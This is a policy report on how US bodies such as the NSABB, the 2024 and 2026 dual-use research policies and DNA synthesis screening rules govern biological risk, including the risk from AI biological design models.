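# The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity as a model for governing AI-enabled biological risk

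## How the NSABB and federal dual-use research review work

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a committee of outside experts who advise the US government on biological research that could be misused. Its advice has shaped the federal rules under which scientists, universities and funding agencies review such research before it begins. People who worry that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon look to the board because it has worked on a closely related problem for two decades. In November 2024, officials asked it to study AI models as well.

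Biologists call research dual-use when its results can be used to help or to harm people. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, can help doctors prepare for an epidemic or help someone start one. Much of biology is dual-use in some weak sense, so US policy singles out a smaller class called dual use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little change, to cause serious harm.

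### Where the board came from and what it can do

Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone sent anthrax through the US mail. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, then studied how biological research might help people build weapons. Most people call its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee picked out seven kinds of experiment that it wanted experts to discuss before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

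- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The list describes results and names no particular germs. Later rules tied review to a short list of germs, and much of the argument since has been about whether to loosen that requirement. The report also led the government to create the NSABB, as Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

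The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, publishes the board's charter on its *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page. Under the charter, the board advises the Secretary of Health and Human Services, the NIH director and other federal agencies, but it has no power to approve, stop or inspect a project. The Secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from fields including virology, law enforcement and scientific publishing, though the roster on the same page lists only five. Federal departments also send non-voting members. An NIH employee calls every meeting and approves every agenda.

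The Secretary of Health and Human Services signed the board's current charter in April 2024, and it lapses after two years unless the department renews it. The charter provides for about three meetings a year, but NIH lists one in 2023, one in 2024 and none between May 2017 and January 2020. The board's estimated annual cost is $147,127, plus 0.2 of a staff year. A board that small can study a policy, but it could not review a steady flow of individual projects, so others review those.

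### The bird flu papers

The board did review individual pieces of research in one famous case, which involved H5N1 bird flu. The virus was devastating bird populations and had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams showed that altered forms of the virus could travel through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Kawaoka's team worked with a hybrid virus that killed none of the ferrets. The finding mattered for public health because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But the manuscripts, which the teams had sent to *Science* and *Nature*, also held enough detail to help others make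 such a virus.

US officials asked the board for its opinion. In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the members unanimously recommended that neither paper appear in full. The journals could publish the general findings, but not the details needed to repeat the experiments. Scientists disagreed about this advice. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to suspend this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

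Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their manuscripts, and the government asked the board to review them again. The members met in private on March 29 and 30, 2012, with new data and a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did. They also disagreed about the benefits. Most members expected that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The six dissenters replied that existing surveillance could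 not spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, and that laboratory mutations might not resemble those that arise in nature.

*One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns giving a more practical reason for the reversal: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work." There was no good international channel for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board's report gives this some support, since both camps called for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them.

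*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) announced in April that Collins and the Secretary had accepted the NSABB's new advice and told the journals. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both without the redactions the board had first wanted.

Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist and one of the board's first members, remembers these events differently. He recalled that the journals, the authors and NIH did not heed the initial recommendation, according to the National Academies account of the 2025 workshop. No redacted version ever appeared, but the board had voted to reverse that recommendation before either paper came out, and NIH accepted the second one within three weeks. Imperiale's broader complaint was that "the publication stage is way too late in the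 process" to stop anything. The whole board took much the same view in 2012, when it urged the government to deal with dual-use concerns early in a project.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, RAND, 2025) notes that the board had no legal authority to block the papers or demand changes. Its recommendations carried weight because officials took them to the journals. The first recommendation also required an agency to decide who should see the full results, which the board could not provide. The government chose when the members would reconsider.

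### The rules that followed

The board proposed a general system for reviewing dual-use research in 2007. Successive administrations did not officially respond until the bird flu papers revived the subject, according to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*. A policy issued at the end of March 2012 applied to federally funded projects that used any of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and that experts could reasonably expect to produce any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. If a project met both conditions and counted as dual-use research of concern (DURC), the funding agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan for reducing the risks. A companion policy of 2014 gave universities and other institutions their own duties. Epstein points out that these rules would have caught both bird flu experiments when the teams first proposed them.

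In 2014 a series of accidents at government laboratories, including the shipment of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials, prompted a pause in funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. During the pause, the board recommended a new approach in which the need for extra review would depend on the pathogen a project was likely to create, whatever organism the scientists started with. The White House adopted the idea in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services turned it into a working framework that December. Proposals to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" then went to a panel above the funding agency.

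Very few proposals went through review under that framework. Epstein counts four in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

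In 2022 NIH asked the board to review the whole system. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that the members unanimously approved a draft with 13 recommendations in January 2023, and the final report came out in March. The members thought the 2017 definition was too narrow because it covered only pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. Epstein observes that the virus behind COVID-19 was only modestly virulent. The board wanted to include moderate cases and to end the exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine work. For DURC, it wanted to replace the list of 15 agents with all human, animal and plant pathogens. It also recommended a single policy, with equivalent oversight for all such research in the United States, regardless of who funded it.

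### One project under the 2024 policy

The United States Government (2024) merged the earlier rules in May 2024 and adopted much of this advice, though not the part about private funding. The 2026 policy has since replaced the merged version, but officials and researchers had the 2024 procedure to consult when they first asked how to treat AI models. That procedure sorted research into two categories, and a project had to meet all three tests in a category's column to fall into it.

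| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A listed agent or toxin | A pathogen with pandemic potential, or any pathogen that the work is likely to turn into one |
| Expected result | Any of nine, such as greater transmissibility, virulence or resistance to treatment | A pathogen that spreads more easily in humans, makes them sicker or better evades their immunity; or work with an extinct pandemic pathogen or a known enhanced one |
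| Final judgement | The work is DURC | The work is likely to produce, use or transfer an enhanced or extinct pandemic pathogen that may pose a significant threat |
| Federal review | Funding agency | Funding agency and a department-level panel |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every six months |

The policy called the product of Category 2 work a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A PEPP is one that scientists have altered so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or gets past existing immunity, and so may pose a significant threat.

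Suppose a university virologist asked NIH to fund an experiment like Fouchier's. The virologist would make the first assessment by comparing the virus and the expected result with the policy's lists. H5N1 was a listed agent and greater transmissibility was a listed result, so the project might belong in Category 1. If experts would also expect it to yield a virus able to spread widely among people, it might belong in Category 2, which had the stricter procedure. The result only had to be "reasonably anticipated," meaning that experts would see a non-trivial chance of it. Results that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

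The virologist would flag the project in the grant application. NIH would first judge its scientific merit and, if it was considering funding the work, notify the university. The university's institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with expertise in biosafety, would check the virologist's assessment and decide which category applied. Members who worked on the project or had a financial interest in it had to recuse themselves. The university then had 30 days to report the result to NIH, which would verify it.

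Next, the IRE and the virologist would weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan for the experiments and the communication of their results. The university would have 90 days to send the plan to NIH. For a Category 1 project, NIH would decide whether the benefits justified the risks. A Category 2 project would go to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services, made up of officials outside the chain of command of the office that might fund it. The panel would ask, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It would then make a recommendation, and a senior official would make the final funding decision.

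The experiments could not start until the agency had approved the plan. If a project outside both categories unexpectedly began to resemble Category 1 or 2 work, the researcher had to stop and report it. Agencies could request a review themselves, but review usually depended on the researcher noticing the risk.

The policy lacked the force of law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains, and bound institutions through the terms of their federal grants. An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for the project and for its other life sciences research. Where agencies had the legal authority, they were to make institutions with federal grants oversee their privately funded projects too. A company that took no federal money for life sciences was only strongly encouraged to comply, and research done by computation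 alone came under voluntary guidance. Epstein concludes that the government would need either a new law or new regulations under the existing statute on especially dangerous pathogens, the "select agents", to reach private laboratories.

### Too vague, too broad or still too narrow

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, the kind of people who would have had to run this system. Most supported the policy's aims. But even with the text in front of them, some could not tell what words such as "reasonably" and "likely" covered, what a mitigation plan should contain or what inspectors would look for. One participant pointed out that altering a microbe's host range was among the listed results and that scientists on campus did this "all the time"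 with organisms of moderate risk. Several objected that the government had added work without adding money. The organisers invited the participants through professional networks, and the policy had not yet taken effect, so the findings are informed predictions from a small group.

Scientists had raised similar objections to the board's draft in January 2023. Gronvall told NSABB that a "reasonable expectation" of transmissibility was too subjective a standard and would slow or stop necessary work. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher at Emory University, warned that more review would delay surveillance of H5N1 outbreaks. Felicia Goodrum, an immunobiologist, worried especially about young researchers.

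One argument for a broad scope is that a list of 15 agents, though easy to apply, leaves out every dangerous organism that its drafters did not think of. The 2024 policy covered all the select agents, of which the Congressional Research Service counted 68, and a number of other pathogens. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told the board that it was right to focus on what a project was likely to produce and that the rules should also cover private research. The bioethicist Nir Eyal also wanted outside review regardless of who funded the research. Some of the practitioners at the workshop wanted binding regulation because rules that work through grants do not cover anyone who does not need a grant.

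The policy's breadth is hard to separate from its vagueness. A rule about outcomes can cover unlisted organisms, but someone has to predict the outcome before the experiment. One workshop participant said that people need a list for guidance but then treat anything not on it as permitted. Participants asked for worked examples and a telephone number for questions, which would have eased the problem without narrowing the policy. It is also hard to argue that the older, narrower definition of pandemic research covered enough, since there were only four reviews in seven years.

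Epstein thought the 2024 policy was still too loose in some respects. It dropped a 2017 condition that any enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which had kept scientists from building purely speculative ones. It also covered only changes to "any pathogen", so it did not cover converting a harmless microbe into a dangerous one or designing a new pathogen from scratch, since neither starts from an existing pathogen. Epstein did not expect anyone to manage either soon, and thought that changing a few words would close both gaps.

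## How the review rules treat computational biology and AI models

The 2024 policy governed work on physical organisms and toxins. It did not cover in silico research, which is done by computation alone, such as designing a virus on a computer without making it. Section 6.2.2 encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational work, whoever funded it, if the work could produce models "directly enabling the design" of a PEPP or of a new biological agent or toxin. *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (London, 2025) reproduces the passage along with part J.2 of the guidance that accompanied the policy. The philosopher Alex John London co-chaired the National Academies workshop on publishing in silico research.

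In Part J.2, officials gave the example of a tool that predicts which changes to a genetic or protein sequence would make a dangerous pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies once someone synthesised it. Researchers building such a tool, or one with comparable risks, were to consider how others might misuse it, using the guidance's existing questions about laboratory work. They could then publish in full, in part or not at all. They could also consult their funding agency. Best practices were still under development, according to the guidance.

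Those three choices suit a journal article better than a model. A developer can post a model for anyone to download, or keep it on a server and let approved users send it requests. "Partial publication" might cover the second arrangement, but J.2 did not discuss it. The whole assessment was also voluntary for laboratories.

### The board's AI assignment

Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that NSABB members had discussed software that could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster. The board later received a formal assignment on the subject at a one-hour virtual meeting on November 21, 2024. The NIH (2024) agenda allotted fifteen minutes for officials to present the task and fifteen for the board to discuss it.

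The task was large. According to the text on the board's page, NIH wanted ways to identify and reduce the risks of in silico research, of computational models (including biological design tools) and of the datasets that developers could use to train them. The board was to concentrate on anything that could directly enable the design of a PEPP or a new agent posing a significant threat to public health. It was also to preserve as much of the benefit of the research as possible. Among the options it had to explore were:

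- evaluations that measure both the ability and the propensity of AI models to help with specific dual-use tasks in biology;
- safeguards on models already in use, such as filters on the interface through which users send requests, and "Know Your Customer" checks on who those users are;
- "structured access", in which a developer hosts a model and controls how people use it;
- rules for sharing results and datasets in journals, preprints and repositories;
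- clear criteria for judging information hazards, meaning knowledge that could itself help someone cause harm;
- ways to build federal standards for managing the misuse of AI models into the development and release of biological ones.

J.2 had dealt mainly with a researcher deciding what to publish. This assignment also covered what a developer should do once a model is released and strangers are using it.

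The assignment went to a working group of 12 people, listed in NIH's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster*, dated January 17, 2025. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University co-chaired it. The other members included London, the computer scientists Su-In Lee and T. M. Murali, and specialists in epidemiology, genetic engineering and vaccine development. None of the 12 came from a company that builds large general-purpose AI models, although the assignment included safeguards that such companies operate.

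Nothing public has come of the assignment so far. On September 1, 2026, the board's page still listed it as current work but showed no meeting after November 2024 and no report after March 2023. Under the charter, the full board must normally deliberate on a working group's advice before it goes to officials. NIH must also give public notice of the board's meetings. The group may have drafted something, but the board does not appear to have adopted it.

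The board's own legal position is also uncertain. Its two-year charter expired on April 7, 2026, and no renewal seems to have appeared. The page still carried the expired version in September, although it had been updated to name Levinson as chair, where the 2024 agenda had named Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University. The apparent lapse does not mean that the government abolished the board. A federal statute requires the health secretary to have one, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, and the charter gives the board's duration as "Continuing". But under the law on federal advisory committees, a board with a lapsed charter cannot act until the department files a new one. With five voting members left, three would make a quorum.

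### From review to prohibition

The assignment rested on the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, in Executive Order 14292, President Trump ordered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) work, broadly research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime.

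OSTP missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), carries the date July 20, 2026. It lists seven outcomes:

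- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
- disrupting useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist drugs or other protective measures, or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
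- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research is DGOF if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or carries a "substantial risk" of doing so, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The definition depends mainly on the second condition to limit its scope, because the list of outcomes, like the 2024 list, covers routine work on fairly harmless microbes. The 2026 policy forbids federal agencies to fund DGOF research, whereas the Fink committee wanted experts to discuss much the same kinds of experiments.

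The new policy also defines a second class, potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which could produce one of the outcomes it lists but may turn out not to be DGOF. Agencies can fund this work only after a new independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single committee for the whole government, has reviewed it. Before that review, the researcher and the university's institutional review entity (IRE) write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that it is no longer DGOF, whereas under the 2024 policy a risk-reduction plan could make a dangerous experiment acceptable.

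The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days, and must do so within 30 when an agency needs an answer for a declared health or agricultural emergency or for national security. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the definitions, and each year the ITPRB may audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who answer no. This addresses a weakness in the old system, which depended on researchers to flag their own work.

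An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies must also require recipients to agree that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly. A researcher whose project unexpectedly begins to look like DGOF must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the problem can also lead to penalties.

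Much of this system has yet to appear. The ITPRB was due within 90 days, by October 18, 2026. The policy's opening section sets a 180-day deadline for the agencies' guidance, but its implementation section sets a deadline of 120 days, or November 17. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter one. By early December there was no sign that the ITPRB had been announced or that NIH had issued guidance on DGOF, though an agency may have acted without much publicity. NIH is keeping the projects it flagged in 2025 on hold until both are in place.

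### Three kinds of board

The NSABB studies a policy when officials ask it to, and grants don't have to wait for its advice. The ITPRB would review individual proposals, and an agency could not fund potential DGOF research without sending it there. Formally, the ITPRB also only makes recommendations. The policy leaves the funding decision with the agency and does not explain what happens if the two disagree. The ITPRB is also less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. However, its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a report every year.

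A bill that Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024, S. 4667, would have gone further by creating a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency whose approval other agencies would need before funding high-risk life sciences research. Congress did not pass it in that session. The board could have blocked funding, which neither the NSABB nor, formally, the ITPRB can do. A later administration would also have needed Congress to abolish the board, whereas the White House replaced the 2024 policy on its own authority. But the bill, like the policy, worked through federal funding, so it would not have covered a laboratory or AI company that took no public money. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all DGOF research would take new legislation.

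### The case for the 2026 policy and the case against it

Officials argue that some experiments are too dangerous to justify, whatever their benefits. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls this the policy's first principle in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The others are that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for how they report them. HHS, the health department, says the rules are now based on what an experiment might cause instead of a limited list of pathogens. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the department's preparedness office, describes the result as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

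Many scientists find the policy unclear. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' professional society, called the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous and warned that the ban would leave the country less able to fight infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to prevent and treat illness. Gigi Gronvall, who had also criticised the NSABB's 2023 draft, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy seemed intended "to put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon that agencies could implement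 it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

The text supports Lipsitch's point. As in the 2024 policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if there is a non-trivial chance of it. The text does not specify how much more than a non-trivial chance makes a "substantial risk", although that difference determines which research the government may fund. A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so the rule keeps some of the old balancing even though officials present it as a flat prohibition.

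The projects paused in 2025 suggest how a broad reading works in practice. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), put their number at 40 and reported that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials chose those projects under the executive order, before the ITPRB existed, and a competent review body might release many of them. For now, critics can cite stalled projects, while the officials' case depends on the ITPRB, which has not visibly started work.

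### What the 2026 policy does about computation

The new policy is more permissive on AI than its title suggests. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists develop models or use them "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves an "entity of concern". That means work done in a country the government has listed, or outside the United States by a listed institution or person. The policy applies in full once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computational work.

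The policy also directs OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology meets AI. It sets no date for the group's first meeting, does not require the group to report, and gives it no power to review anything, although Nextgov describes it as a new oversight body that will review how people use the technology. The expertise the policy requires on the ITPRB includes cybersecurity but neither AI nor computational biology, though the ITPRB may add other fields.

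The policy's definition of "life sciences research", however, explicitly includes bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. Institutions with federal life sciences funding have to check all their life sciences research against the policy's categories, and the harms that count as "significant negative societal consequences" can include an information hazard. So the policy exempts computational work from the ban but does not clearly exempt it from the paperwork. A researcher seeking federal money to train a biological model would probably have to state in writing that the project is not DGOF. Agency guidance could easily settle whether that statement is required.

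The policy also dropped Section 6.2.2 and part J.2 when it replaced the 2024 policy, and it contains no similar advice on assessing a model before release. The NSABB's assignment still refers to the old definitions of DURC and PEPP.

### One project under both policies

Suppose a federally funded university laboratory trains a model that designs biological sequences. The laboratory uses the model to list promising candidates, then applies for a grant to build one.

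While the laboratory is training the model, neither policy requires a risk review. If its scientists thought the model could directly enable the design of a PEPP, the guidance for the 2024 policy encouraged but did not require them to assess the risks with their university's IRE and plan how to share the model. Under the 2026 policy, they would check the project against the definitions, probably declare that it was not DGOF, and continue. However, the government could not fund the work if they had a partner at a listed foreign institution.

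The list of candidates is harder to classify. Under the 2024 guidance, the scientists would have considered whether to publish all of it, part of it or none. The 2026 policy allows them to produce it, since the exemption covers designing new agents by computer. A list of dangerous designs might well be an information hazard, but the definition of DGOF covers research "with a biological agent", and a file of sequences is not obviously one. Under the policy, institutions should avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but there is no procedure for deciding whether a list, or the model behind it, would do so.

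Compulsory review begins when the laboratory proposes to build something. Under the 2024 policy, the lead scientist and the IRE would have checked the design against two categories. A design that started from no existing pathogen might have escaped review, one of the gaps Epstein identified. The 2026 policy seems to close this gap by covering plans to "create or modify" an agent. The scientist and the IRE would have to analyse the risks before submitting the proposal. If the work was potential DGOF, the ITPRB would examine it before it was funded, and if it was DGOF, the agency would have to reject the proposal.

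By that stage the model and the list already exist, and the laboratory may have put both online months earlier. Refusing the grant would keep this laboratory from building the design with federal money, but would not stop someone elsewhere who had downloaded the same file and could pay for the work privately. That person would still need to obtain the DNA.

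## Executive Order 14110 and the screening of synthetic DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it to them. Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking what customers order and who they are ("nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA). It can catch a dangerous design when someone tries to have it made, whether or not an AI model produced the design.

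Gene synthesis companies first screened DNA orders voluntarily. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private developers wrote software for checking orders in the mid-2000s, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Executive Order 14110, an order about AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, included a plan to make screening a condition of federal research funding. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the DNA provisions a possible surprise and took them as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety.

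### What the order required of AI developers

In Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make AI companies report on "potential dual-use foundation models" (broadly, powerful models that could pose serious security risks). Companies had to describe their training plans, explain how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it produces), and share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use. This section of the order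 did not expressly require companies to run those tests.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Biological models tend to be much smaller than general chatbots, so the higher threshold alone would probably not have covered them. But both thresholds measured the computing used in training, not what the finished model could do, so a small model trained on unusually dangerous data would not have been covered. Because the duty fell on companies, a university laboratory that trained a sequence-design model would probably not have had to report it.

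Officials could demand information under these provisions but could not delay or block a release. Unlike the dual-use research rules, the reporting duty applied to private companies whether or not they took federal money.

The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department had to consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators, then recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, release and use of risky models. The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a National Academies study of how AI could raise or lower biological risks, including the role of models trained on biological data and of pathogen datasets that the government owns or funds. Agencies also had to review their public data for anything that might help someone build any of these weapons,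 including by training an AI system.

### How the 2024 screening framework worked

Biden gave OSTP, the White House science office, 180 days to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out on April 29, 2024, and gave funding agencies another 180 days to make it a condition of their grants. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) published guides to compliance, which set out most of the procedure:

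1. A scientist spending federal life sciences money had to buy synthetic DNA or RNA, or a machine for making it, from a company that followed the framework.
2. The company attested that it did so, either on a public website or in a statement to both the customer and the funding agency.
3. The company compared each order with the genetic sequences of agents that the government already regulates. If one of those was the best match for part of the order, that part counted as a "sequence of concern".
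4. If an order contained a sequence of concern, the company checked that the customer was legitimate. It could exempt sequences that matched a regulated agent but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity.
5. The company reported orders that might be illegitimate.

Only the buyer was formally bound. The standard attestation form, reproduced on omb.report, describes the framework as recommending these steps to providers. A provider could ignore them but would then lose its federally funded customers. Providers could also choose their own screening software, and the government relied mainly on their own statements that they were using it.

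In the framework's first stage, providers checked every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of a DNA or RNA sequence. In the second stage, due to start on October 13, 2026, they would check every stretch of 50 and also look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity but come from unregulated organisms. The shorter length matters because people can join small pieces of DNA into longer ones. The White House replaced the framework about three weeks after that date, so the second stage had little time to have any effect.

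Benchtop synthesizers are a harder problem because they make DNA inside the laboratory, so no outside supplier sees an order for the sequence. The framework covered sales of the machines, and according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, their manufacturers had the same attestation duty as DNA providers.

Dual-use research review and the framework both attached a condition to federal money, but they examined different things. A university's IRE has to judge a planned experiment, while a DNA provider only compares a sequence with a database and checks the customer. Screening therefore avoids much of the argument over what a scientist should "reasonably" anticipate, and it does not depend on the scientist noticing a danger. However, a provider can only recognise sequences that resemble something already known to be dangerous. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening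 tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that screening software can miss some sequences that AI has redesigned, although upgraded tools do better.

### Buyers with no federal grant

A start-up funded by investors or a private individual could buy DNA from a company that did no screening. The framework also placed no duty on AI developers as developers. If an AI company trained a biological model with its own money, and a privately funded customer used the model to design a sequence and ordered the DNA, the funding condition would never apply.

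One reply is that a large provider won't run separate systems for federal grantees and everyone else. Some evidence supports this. Elegen (2024), a DNA manufacturer in California, attested that it screens "each ordered sequence" and checks every customer whose order contains a sequence of concern. The attestation doesn't limit these checks to federally funded customers. When two senators proposed similar rules for the whole industry in 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said many leading US biotechnology firms already met the proposed standards. OSTP also expected that other research funders might adopt its requirements.

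However, Elegen's attestation is one company's account of its own practices, and leading firms are the most likely to screen anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. In the preamble to its new screening policy, the government similarly complains that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

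The share of the market that screens is also a poor measure of safety, because someone planning an attack can look for a supplier that doesn't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio. The group wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and enough uncertainty about the rest that a bad actor can't easily tell which of them might let an order through. A funding rule can work against the second goal, because federal grantees need to know which suppliers comply, and a public list of those suppliers also helps an attacker guess which others don't.

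### What survived the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The revocation removed the order's basis for making AI companies report on their models. The screening framework lasted longer. The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about regulating AI, but both wanted DNA orders screened. In Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treated gene synthesis screening as a critical safeguard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

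The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late by NTI's count. Under the new policy, NIST will set standards for screening and test the organisations that do it, whereas the old framework relied mainly on suppliers' attestations. The health department will keep a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training company. To qualify, suppliers must:

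- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify who their customers are;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep their screening records for at least eight years.

A benchtop synthesizer must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Grantees who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the 2026 policy on dangerous research, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

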